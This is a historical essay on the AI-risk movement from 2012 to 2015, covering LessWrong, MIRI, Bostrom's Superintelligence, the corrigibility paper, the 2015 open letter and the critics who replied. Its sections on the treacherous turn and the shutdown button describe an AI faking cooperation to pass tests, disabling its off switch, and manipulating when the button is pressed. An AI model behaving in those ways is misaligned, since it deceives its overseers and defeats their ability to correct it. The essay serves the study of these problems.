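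In July 2012 the New York Observer put the community on its cover, under the headline "Faith, Hope, and Singularity: Entering the Matrix with New York's Futurist Set". The headline alludes to the Bible and to *The Matrix*, a film Yudkowsky had used as an example of how not to think about AI. The article also repeated a rumour that the site had removed the basilisk discussion after a reader had a nervous breakdown, which seems to be a retelling of the nightmares Roko had mentioned. In a forum thread also titled *Faith, Hope, and Singularity*, a member who knew the groups in Toronto and Waterloo said the article described nothing like the community he had met. A moderator removed the link to the article, but after several people objected, the link went back up with a tag so that search engines would give it no weight.

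Google had recently hired Ray Kurzweil, the best-known prophet of the Singularity, as a director of engineering when the mathematician Cathy O'Neil wrote *Singularity Institute and Google* (2013) on her blog, mathbabe. She said it didn't matter to her whether the Singularity ever happened. She worried instead about what would follow if people who believed in it controlled a powerful company. A reader who worked at Google agreed that the company was becoming more ideological and less technical.

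### "Our phyg"

LessWrong's *Criticisms of the rationalist movement* acknowledges that people have often called the site a cult, with Yudkowsky as its leader. Members joked about this, and wrote the word as "phyg", which is "cult" with each letter moved 13 places in the alphabet, so that search engines would not connect the word with the site. When Alexander asked for short descriptions of LessWrong in 2012, one respondent offered "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter".

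They had serious replies too. Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that he became less worried about being a cult leader after he saw people make the same accusation, in the same tone, against Paul Graham, the investor who ran the technology forum Hacker News. A member who had criticized the institute's claims cited his karma of more than 1,700 as proof that the site rewarded dissent. Another, in the *Faith, Hope, and Singularity* thread, admitted that Yudkowsky was "weird" but thought that being open about it was a good strategy.

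After the 2011 survey results appeared, one LessWrong member noted that critics would have called it groupthink if 83.5 per cent of respondents, rather than 16.5 per cent, had named unfriendly AI. That is probably true, and the actual figure is good evidence against the claim that LessWrong's readers all believed the same thing about AI. It is a weaker answer to complaints about Yudkowsky's authority. Readers could earn thousands of points for doubting his predictions, but for years they could not discuss the basilisk on the site because he had decided that it might be dangerous.

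## From the Singularity to the control problem, 2012 to 2014

While outsiders argued about whether LessWrong was a cult, the Singularity Institute was rewriting its arguments for academics who would not read the forum. Muehlhauser, its director since 2011, thought Yudkowsky had made the case needlessly hard for them to follow. *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's long 2001 document, invented its own terms, such as "supergoals" for what philosophers call final goals, and cited hardly any earlier work.

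*AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series that Muehlhauser posted on LessWrong in 2012, assumed that AI might either wipe people out or help them build a utopia, and asked what people should do about it. The opening post listed about two dozen questions, from how to prevent an arms race to whether researchers could work on Friendly AI from a seastead, a floating settlement at sea. The posts that followed in March covered history, and the last of them traced the idea of dangerous machines through novels, lectures and half-forgotten books. Muehlhauser wrote that the ideas had changed as they passed from mind to mind over decades, rather than coming to "a Few Great Men" all at once.

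Wei Dai doubted that writing this history was worth Muehlhauser's time. Muehlhauser answered that it could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" of Yudkowsky, and that he had also hoped to find a good idea that was new to him, but had found none. Under an earlier post in the series, readers complained that the passages about Yudkowsky sounded like a school history textbook. One reported that seeing his work summarised had cut their hero worship by 20 to 40 per cent.

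The history also linked the argument to respected figures such as Turing and Good, whom an academic might listen to even if they would ignore a blogger. But an argument's age is no evidence that it is right, and much of the timeline is fiction.

### Chapters with replies

By March 2012 the institute had more peer-reviewed publications due that year than it had produced in the previous eleven years combined. Two of them were chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection from the academic publisher Springer. The book pairs many of its chapters with short replies by other contributors, so the institute's researchers appeared alongside their critics, including Hanson.

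In the chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that there is a substantial chance people will create human-level AI before 2100. If they do, the chapter argues, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that such an explosion could destroy everything people value if it is uncontrolled, or benefit them enormously if it is controlled. Their argument relied on advantages that any human-level program would have over a person, such as running on more hardware, copying itself and editing its own code. They said they did not assume that computers would keep getting faster at the same rate or that progress would accelerate.

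Muehlhauser had posted parts of a draft on the forum under his username, lukeprog (2011), as *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*. It opened with the claim that humans may create human-level AI this century. A reader complained that the sentence "says so little" and suggested adding that many experts believed it. The reader was right that "may" commits a writer to almost nothing, but the suggested change would make the sentence a claim about what experts believe rather than about AI.

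Muehlhauser wrote the other chapter, "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", with Louie Helm, a colleague at the institute. They imagined an all-powerful genie that would return in fifty years to collect a set of moral principles and enforce them exactly, everywhere. Most principles that philosophers have proposed look alarming when enforced this way. A genie told to maximize pleasure, for instance, might do away with people and fill the universe with whatever feels pleasure most efficiently. The chapter then supports the old argument that value is complicated with evidence that a psychologist could check, drawing on psychology and neuroscience to show that people don't know exactly what they value. Muehlhauser and Helm recommended working from what people would want if they were better informed and thought more clearly.

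Muehlhauser expressed more certainty when writing for the general public. *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser, 2013) opens with "Sometime this century, machines will surpass human levels of intelligence and ability", whereas he and Salamon had defended only a "substantial chance" of this. An earlier announcement of the book added that the human era would then be over, but the later opening omits this.

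The book began as a series called "Facing the Singularity", the title used on the Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser* page. Replacing "Singularity" with "Intelligence Explosion" made the title more exact, but a LessWrong reader called Dannil thought the new title was too dry for such an emotional book, which was partly the story of Muehlhauser's own conversion.

### Bostrom names two of the premises

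*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in May 2012, gave two of the community's premises their lasting names. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could in principle pursue almost any ultimate aim, however clever or stupid it is. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence is one axis of a graph and goals are the other, almost any point represents a possible agent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain means would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

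Bostrom hedged the orthogonality thesis with the words "more or less", which allow for exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also used "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which let him avoid an old dispute in moral philosophy about whether preferences can be irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replied that the man might still be an excellent planner, and that planning ability is what makes a machine powerful.

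Bostrom handled moral truth in the same way. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, as Yudkowsky had assumed in 1997, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them. This is a better defence of the orthogonality thesis than counting possible minds, but the thesis is modest. It concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and gives no probability that engineers will build a bad one. Bostrom did add that a machine that values only the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare.

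Bostrom listed five means on which agents would converge. Four were already on Omohundro's list: survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence and more resources. The fifth was better technology. He called Omohundro's papers pioneering but disliked the word "drive", observing that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, though most people have good reason to.

Bostrom also disagreed with Omohundro on some details. Omohundro had expected machines to remove every inconsistency from their preferences so that nobody could exploit them. Bostrom thought an agent would lose little by keeping a few if it never met anyone cunning enough to exploit them. He expected some agents to change their own goals, perhaps to persuade others to trust them, and some to do without extra intelligence. His example of the latter was the sea squirt, which swims about when young until it finds a good rock, then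 attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain.

He was more pessimistic about limited goals than the usual paperclip example suggests. A machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking its count, acquiring more resources for each new round of tests. Each check helps less than the last, but no other action would serve its goal better. This argument holds only if acquiring the extra resources doesn't interfere with the goal. A machine that risked being scrapped for seizing them would have a reason to stop.

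Bostrom made the strongest version of his claim about resources only for a superintelligence without serious rivals. He wrote that possible rivals would introduce strategic complications that people did not yet fully understand. Neither thesis therefore supports the premise about decisive power, on which the case for extinction depended most. He concluded that "we cannot blithely assume" a superintelligence will share human values or leave people alone, which is a much weaker claim than saying it will kill them.

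Naming the theses made it possible to accept one and deny another. Yudkowsky soon used the names himself, in a May 2013 post that reduced his case to five theses, including orthogonality and convergent instrumental goals. Pablo's *Orthogonality thesis*, an entry on a forum for effective altruists, lists the post beside Bostrom's paper.

### Ninety-five dates

Academics making the argument also had to give dates or explain why they gave none. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute, and Kaj Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s, that researchers for the Singularity Institute had collected. Ninety-five of these said when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where somebody had given a range.

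Armstrong and Sotala had theoretical reasons to expect poor forecasts. Experts judge well when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting AI had either advantage. They also distinguished progress by "grind", the steady work that a project manager can schedule, from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of the latter was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859, and they thought hardly anyone would try to predict when it would be proved. Many forecasters had only calculated when computers would match the brain's processing power, without showing that AI needed no new ideas.

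The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years after the forecast, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. A similar pattern appeared in 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying, and found it was wrong. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 had chosen a date within five years of their expected death.

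The study's best-known finding, that experts predict no differently from anybody else, depended on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public spreadsheet never sorted people into experts and non-experts. It had a column for predictions that rested on "expert authority", and 62 entries had that label, exactly the number of supposed experts. Kurzweil, Good and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

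Katja Grace ran AI Impacts, which had by then removed duplicates and other doubtful entries and cut the 95 predictions to 65. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives median dates for forecasts made since 2000, and Armstrong recalculated how far ahead each group looked:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in 75 years or more | Median date, forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
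| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups seem to differ, though they are small, and the last two medians each come from only six people. The people trying to build AGI expected it 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts also found that forecasts made in public tended to be earlier than those from surveys of similar people, perhaps because someone with a surprising date is more likely to announce it.

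The advice to be much less certain still holds after the correction, because it rests on the disagreement and the lack of feedback. It had some effect. In a May 2013 post on the institute's blog, Muehlhauser wrote that nobody could be confident that AI would come within 30 years or that it would take more than 100. Armstrong told an interviewer that his own forecast was five to eighty years. His later paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous predictions, including Omohundro's, and again recommended more uncertainty, as he told LessWrong in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. But Muehlhauser's popular book still had an unqualified "will" at the start.

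### The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI

In December 2012 Singularity University, a Californian company that teaches courses on new technology, bought the Singularity Summit. The Singularity Institute agreed to change its name to avoid being confused with the company. On 30 January it announced that it was now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2013). It admitted that the new name hardly described its work, but its market research suggested that this was an advantage. Researchers had said they might feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". They also pointed out that an institute's work can change, which is why universities choose general names.

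LessWrong readers had mixed feelings about the new name. One disliked it but suspected this was just nostalgia. Another was glad to lose the word "Singularity", which they felt had stopped meaning anything and gave newcomers strange ideas.

The Singularity Institute's work changed along with its name. The Center for Applied Rationality took over the workshops on reasoning, and MIRI kept only the research. The institute had long described much of its activity as "movement-building", which its new website presented as past work. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the purpose on its tax forms until 2006 was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By 2013 its mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, whoever builds it.

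The research had started before the Singularity Institute changed its name. In November 2012 the institute held a week-long workshop for Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. The four studied how machines could reason about their own reasoning. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski had proved that a rich enough formal language cannot define which of its own sentences are true. The workshop showed that a system can still assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, with arbitrarily small errors. A self-improving AI would need something like this to judge whether it could trust the next version of itself. The result is a long way from a safe machine, but other mathematicians could check it, unlike the thought experiments about paperclip-making AIs in blog posts.

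### *Superintelligence*

Muehlhauser told LessWrong in March 2012 that Bostrom was writing a book to organize a decade of work by the two institutes, much of it unpublished. Readers kept asking when it would appear. In May 2013 Muehlhauser gave a 75 per cent chance that it would come out between October 2013 and April 2014, but by September he had changed the range to between March 2014 and June 2015. Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in July 2014.

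Much of Bostrom's book was familiar to forum readers. It discussed Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces, Hanson's economy of copied minds and Karnofsky's idea of AI as a tool. One chapter reused *The Superintelligent Will*. Bostrom also wrote sympathetically about Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for choosing a machine's values, which was to have the machine work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and then aim for that.

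The treatment of takeoff was tidier than anything in the 2008 debate. Bostrom wrote that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to

optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

where optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If recalcitrance stays constant while the system does most of the work on itself, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also falls as the system improves, growth is faster than exponential, as in the third column of the toy model of the Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute. The formula doesn't reveal how recalcitrance behaves near human level, which was the thing in dispute. Bostrom judged that a takeoff, if one began, would probably be explosive, and Hanson was not persuaded.

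Bostrom's larger addition was a survey of possible remedies. He called the task of keeping a superintelligence from harming its makers' interests the "control problem", and divided the methods into two kinds. Capability control limits what the machine can do, for example by confining it, rewarding it for cooperating, keeping it from becoming too intelligent, or installing tripwires like those Tallinn had suggested to Karnofsky. Motivation selection shapes what it is motivated to do, through written rules, modest goals, values it works out for itself, or starting with a mind that already has decent values. Bostrom thought capability control could only be a temporary measure. Yudkowsky had held the same view in 2008, but he had mostly dismissed the alternatives, while Bostrom described how each might fail.

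He also gave more space to what governments and rival projects might do, and proposed that anyone who develops superintelligence should do so for the benefit of all humanity. The plan for one small team to get there first has almost vanished from the book. Bostrom warned in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong. His central claim was that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of creating a superintelligence, and he phrased the title of that chapter as a question. (AI researchers' reviews of the book were mixed.)

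### The treacherous turn

The most influential phrase in the book is the "treacherous turn". It describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak, and does so more as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and begins to remake the world to suit its real goals. The idea was older than the book. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer could behave well while it was weak, and *The Superintelligent Will* describes a machine that cooperates until it expects that destroying humanity would let it calculate more digits of pi, at which point its behaviour would "take a sinister turn". Muehlhauser found an example in the 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, in which a computer program fakes its own death so it can grow in secret.

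Bostrom's contribution was to show how a sensible society could bring about an AI disaster. He imagined decades in which robots and driverless vehicles cause accidents, but the smarter ones cause fewer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Experts who predicted disaster have been wrong many times, and careers and profits depend on going ahead. By then a project has an AI that has behaved well in every test, and its makers release it.

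Suppose, using invented numbers, that the makers think it equally likely that the machine's goals are safe or unsafe, and that a safe machine passes 99 per cent of tests. If an unsafe machine passes only 20 per cent, one pass raises the chance that theirs is safe to 83 per cent, and three raise it to 99 per cent. But if an unsafe machine understands what the test is for, it also passes 99 per cent of the time, and the chance stays at 50 per cent however many tests the machine passes. The turn does not always require deceit, as Yudkowsky's example of the machine that wants smiles had already shown.

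The treacherous turn scenario has a gap, because a machine would have to become good at concealment before anyone caught it doing it badly. Children lie clumsily before they lie well. If AIs develop gradually and there are many of them, some should give themselves away, and their makers will learn what to look for. But if the makers respond by adjusting the machines until the bad behaviour stops appearing, they could be training them to hide it better. The treacherous turn is therefore a strong argument against relying on behaviour alone, but a weaker argument for expecting no warning.

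### Twenty-nine weeks on LessWrong

From September 2014 to the end of March 2015, Grace led a weekly reading group on the book on LessWrong, the forum that had supplied some of its ideas. The group ran for 29 instalments, including one on the treacherous turn, and MIRI published a guide to accompany them. Each week Grace summarised a few pages, added notes and other people's objections, and suggested research questions.

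Newcomers to LessWrong had often heard that their objections would disappear once they had read enough of Yudkowsky's Sequences. The reading group instead treated the case as unfinished and asked people to look for places where evidence could change it.

### A button the machine doesn't mind

In December 2014, MIRI published its technical agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. They divided the work into three problems: how a highly reliable agent should reason and decide, how to make an agent tolerate its makers' errors, and how to specify what it should value. Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as director in June 2015, described MIRI's subject as the technical problems of long-term AI safety.

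*Corrigibility*, a paper Soares and Fallenstein wrote with Yudkowsky and Armstrong for a workshop in January 2015, is the clearest example of a warning becoming a research problem. Omohundro had warned that a machine would resist being switched off or changed. A corrigible machine cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason not to. It does not deceive or manipulate them, and it preserves their ability to correct both it and any new machines it builds.

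The paper tries to achieve a small part of this, with a button that makes the machine shut down. Suppose the machine expects a score of *N* if nobody presses the button and *S* if somebody does, and that the chance of a press is *p*. Its expected score is

(1 − *p*)*N* + *pS*

If *N* is 10, *S* is 4 and *p* is one half, the machine's expected value is 7. If disabling the button subtracts 1, the machine would get 9 by doing so, so it disables the button. Raising *S* above *N* would not solve the problem, because the machine would then try to get the button pressed.

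Armstrong had proposed paying the machine compensation of *N* − *S* whenever somebody presses the button. Its expected score becomes

(1 − *p*)*N* + *p*(*S* + *N* − *S*) = *N*

and *p* has dropped out. The machine now expects 10 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it, so it leaves the button alone. When somebody does press it, shutting down is still the best way to earn *S*.

But a machine that is indifferent to the button has no reason to maintain it. If building a helper without a button takes slightly fewer resources, the machine will leave the button out. The formula also has a loophole. Suppose the machine's job goes well half the time, for a score of 20, and badly the other half, for 0, so that *N* is 10. The machine could arrange for people to press the button only when the job is going badly. Every case without a press would then score 20, and the compensation would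 raise the others to 20, doubling the machine's expected score without improving its work.

Soares and colleagues tried several versions and concluded that none met all their requirements. Publishing this failure, on a problem as simple as an off switch, was useful because anyone with the mathematics could now propose a solution and others could show exactly where it failed. The paper models the machine as the rational agent of economics textbooks, with a score that its makers can write down, so the results apply to other designs only as far as they resemble that agent.

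The title of MIRI's agenda also helped to spread the word "alignment". Soares and Fallenstein called a system "aligned" if it reliably pursues goals that are good for people. "Friendly AI" had suggested a machine with a pleasant personality, which Yudkowsky never meant, and "control" suggests holding back something that is trying to escape. "Alignment" suggests neither, and an engineer could use it about a modest program. "Control problem" was the better-known phrase just after Bostrom's book, but "alignment" lasted, as the names of later projects show. Timelines Wiki records an AI Alignment Prize in 2017 and an Alignment Newsletter and Alignment Forum in 2018.

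This table compares Yudkowsky's writings of about 2008 with Bostrom's book and MIRI's agenda:

| | 2008 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the problem** | Friendly AI | The control problem, and soon alignment |
| **Cause** | A self-improving machine, indifferent to people, whose makers gave it the wrong goal | The same, divided into named theses, with rivalry between projects and misleading tests added |
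| **Remedy** | Solve Friendliness first, then build the first superintelligence | A research field working on defined problems, and cooperation between projects |
| **Intended audience** | Blog readers, possible recruits and donors | Philosophers, computer scientists, officials and the general public |
| **Certainty** | Disaster nearly certain in some posts, with no probability given | Disaster a "plausible" default, with a wide range of dates |

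## Public attention and the researchers' dispute, 2014 and 2015

On 1 May 2014, two months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, the national newspaper The Independent published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. Stephen Hawking, a physicist much more famous than Bostrom, wrote it with Stuart Russell and two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. It appeared while the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, and warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history.

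LessWrong's readers would have recognised much of the article. It cites Good and Vinge and names MIRI among four institutes doing serious research on the risks, but it doesn't mention Yudkowsky or the forums. It also argues that if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, people would not just reply "OK, call us when you get here", but that this was more or less how the world was treating AI.

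The article discusses autonomous weapons and lost jobs before machines that might outwit their makers. It never explains why such a machine would harm anyone. The forums had spent years explaining this, with examples of machines built to produce paperclips or smiling faces, but newspaper readers had to supply their own explanation, probably from films.

When the article appeared, Moss (2014) noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were all advisers to the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Jaan Tallinn, who had argued with Karnofsky about tool AI, co-founded the centre.

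In August 2014 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), from The Dragon's Tales, shows that critics were still quoting the line in December. In October Musk told an audience at MIT that building AI was "summoning the demon". The metaphor implied that AI would be malicious, an idea Yudkowsky had tried to remove from accounts of the danger.

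The fullest popular account was *The AI Revolution*, a two-part essay that Tim Urban published in early 2015 on his blog Wait But Why. Urban's version of the paperclip maximizer is Turry, a machine that a small company builds to write friendly notes in convincing handwriting, and that kills everyone so that it can write more of them. He also told readers that the quality of a superintelligence's thought would matter more than its speed, even if it could do ten years' human thinking in five minutes. A MetaFilter thread, *Anxious Avenue vs. Confident Corner* (2015), took its title from his names for the pessimists and the optimists. One reader there responded to the essay's length by posting a version that a program had cut by 99 per cent. Scott Alexander later tested the essay on his own readers as one of four introductions to the subject, and reported the results in Slate Star Codex's *AI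 Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016).

### The open letter

From 2 to 4 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a new volunteer-run nonprofit that Tegmark and Tallinn had helped found, held a private conference in Puerto Rico. It brought leading AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and people who worked on existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who directed the Cambridge centre, wrote that Tallinn helped pay for the meeting and that it led to a set of research priorities.

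The open letter followed on 11 January, with more than 70 signatures according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). More than 11,000 people eventually signed. The letter, published as Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), described AI as making steady progress and said it could bring huge benefits, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty. It recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to avoid "potential pitfalls". Its closest statement to the forums' argument was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

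The words "extinction", "superintelligence" and "intelligence explosion" do not appear in the letter, which also contains no probability, no date and none of the six premises. Yudkowsky had told AGI researchers in 2008 that their projects might kill everybody, whereas the signers told the same field in 2015 that it should next work on the social benefits of its products as well as their abilities. They cited the AAAI panel of 2009 as a precedent, without mentioning that the panel had been sceptical about any large-scale loss of control. A longer document attached to the letter did discuss superintelligent systems that people might be unable to control, but only after covering jobs, law and the reliability of ordinary software.

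This wording let people sign who agreed about little else. Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard both signed, although they had fallen out over the smiling faces. So did Ben Goertzel, who had attacked the "Scary Idea", and Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who were both telling journalists that fear of superintelligence was overblown. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone thought research on reliable AI was worthwhile, but we can infer almost nothing from it about their views on extinction. Some news reports missed this distinction. CIO Australia's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* reported that more than 1,000 people had signed a letter about AI "developing beyond human control".

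*AI Magazine* printed the letter at the end of the year as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015). Its ten listed authors all worked in AI, and none came from MIRI or Bostrom's institute.

On 15 January 2015, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to distribute as grants. The gift was more than 18 times the Singularity Institute's budget for 2009. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, quoted his explanation that "AI safety is important".

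### Russell's wrong objective

In November 2014 the website Edge held a discussion called "The Myth of AI", and Russell contributed a short comment that restated the forums' case in terms an engineer could use. Bostrom's Oxford institute, FHI, posted the comment and told visitors that it described the institute's own position.

Russell wrote that the worry was a machine's ability to make good decisions, "not spooky emergent consciousness". By good decisions he meant ones that score well on an objective a person has written down. That objective may not match what people value, which is very hard to specify. Any sufficiently capable system will also try to keep running and to acquire resources, as Omohundro had argued.

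He then explained why a small omission can matter. If an objective depends on only some of the things a machine controls, the machine will often push the others to extreme values. As an invented example, suppose a machine must divide 100 hectares among farms, factories and parks, and each use is worth the square root of its area. Residents who value all three equally would want about 33 hectares of each. If the machine's objective leaves out parks, it chooses 50 hectares of farms, 50 of factories and no parks, because turning any parkland into farms or factories would raise its score.

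By the residents' own measure, the total value falls from 17.3 to 14.1, a loss of 18 per cent. A town could survive that loss, but not one caused by leaving breathable air out of the objective. The harm depends on what the objective omits and how much of the world the machine controls, so Russell wrote only that the result "may be highly undesirable". He compared it to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

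Russell's version started from a common engineering mistake, giving a machine the wrong objective, and didn't depend on counting possible minds or on a hard takeoff. It also gave engineers a reason to begin work, because he thought that even fairly unintelligent machines would need suitable values to operate among people. But the premise about decisive power was still the weakest part of the case. A wrong objective leads to extinction only if nobody can correct the machine in time, and Russell said little about this beyond observing that a capable system connected to the Internet could have an irreversible effect.

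Russell's remedy differed more from earlier proposals than his argument did. He wanted the whole field to adopt a new goal, intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and to treat it as part of AI, just as containment is part of fusion research. He noted that nobody in the field was asking for regulation of basic research. Goertzel's old objection still applied, because a proof of alignment needs an exact statement of human values, which Russell himself had said would be hard to write.

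### Centuries away

Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, was by then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he didn't know how to work on it productively now.

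Ng had a technical reason for thinking the problem was distant. Translation programs had processed more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime but still translated far worse than people. He concluded that human learning must work differently and that human-level AI would need new ideas. He told Fortune (2015) that the recent successes came mainly from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples to match inputs to outputs, such as pictures to labels. People also learn by looking at the world, which computers did very poorly.

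Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made a similar case in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014). The Roomba was perhaps the most independent robot in wide use. It steered itself around furniture and went back over dirty patches, but it did not know that people or houses exist. Brooks thought that with spectacular luck AI might have the intentions of a lizard in thirty years, and that a machine that could be successfully malevolent was most likely centuries away.

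Brooks supported this with Armstrong and Sotala's study, including its mistaken finding about experts. He took the study to mean that "no one knows, they just guess", which would make his own estimate of centuries a guess too.

Russell answered Brooks with a story from physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good warning against calling something impossible, but it is a single case, and Armstrong and Sotala had collected many confident forecasts of early success that proved wrong. Szilard's idea also took nine years to become a working reactor, so physicists had some time to think about it.

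A better reply was that the case for starting early had never depended on human-level AI arriving soon. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), the writer said he and Bostrom expected it later than AI scientists tended to, and that people should distrust confident claims in either direction. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* described MIRI's position in the same way, saying that nobody could be sure of having enough time because the date was unknown.

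Another contributor to the thread thought Ng's remaining complaint, about productive work, was accurate. MIRI's off-switch paper did at least attempt a well-defined problem. It was fair to question whether its results would apply to machines that nobody had designed yet, and some forum readers shared that doubt. One wrote in *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI* that Brooks was a little glib but that safety research was "probably mostly premature".

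### Whether a machine would want anything

Other critics thought the danger was badly conceived, regardless of when advanced AI might arrive. Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, wrote in December 2014 that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes his comparison with a calculator, which does not start making calculations of its own. He suspected that people were afraid because they worried about becoming irrelevant. A forum reader pointed out in *Etzioni* that he had co-written a paper on AI safety in 1994.

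Bostrom and Russell expected people to give a machine its purpose, not the machine to invent one. In their account people also give it autonomy, as Yudkowsky had told Karnofsky in 2012. Etzioni was right about calculators, and right that intelligence alone doesn't give a program anything to do. But his objection applies to machines that invent their own purposes, as in *The Terminator*, and not to machines that people have given the wrong objective.

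Ng and Brooks both talked of machines "turning evil", which has the same problem. One reader of Ng's interview joked on LessWrong that if AIs could turn evil, the Friendly AI problem would be half solved. The point was that an evil machine would have to care about human good and bad to choose the bad. Brooks's stronger argument was against the premise about decisive power and did not depend on malice. He argued that to defeat people, a machine would need a direct understanding of the world, tools at least as good as human hands, and enough insight into people to outwit them. He thought each of these was far harder than getting an aircraft to land on a branch, which engineers had only just managed.

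Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Bostrom's book in 2015 and thought Bostrom had overstated the difficulty of the ethical problem. Davis suggested choosing some admirable people who are dead, so that the machine can't manipulate them, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He thought a superintelligence could work out what they would have disapproved of by reading their biographies. This is cleverer than Hibbard's proposal about smiles because it uses the machine's own intelligence. But engineers would still have to give the machine the goal of following the instruction as they meant it, before it became too capable to correct.

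Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, the president and a former president of AAAI, wrote in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015) that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity puts on learning and reasoning. Complexity theory studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger. If every extra item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. An AI that faced such problems would gain very little each time it improved itself.

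This is a more exact reason for diminishing returns than Hanson or McDermott had given. But such limits usually apply to finding perfect answers to the hardest cases, and good approximations can take far less computation. Human brains face the same limits, so there is no reason to expect machines to stop at the human level in particular. Dietterich and Horvitz accepted that a self-designing system might still make "significant jumps", and added that nobody had studied this formally in depth.

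### Nearer dangers

The two AAAI presidents spent most of their article on five other risks, which they thought needed attention more urgently:

- **Bugs.** Programmers make mistakes, and software that learns is especially hard to check.
- **Cyberattacks.** An attacker could tamper with the data a system learns from.
- **The Sorcerer's Apprentice.** A passenger tells a car to reach the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 125 miles an hour.
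- **Shared control.** A pilot who suddenly takes over from an autopilot may not understand the situation.
- **Economic effects.** Automation may take jobs and widen the gap between rich and poor.

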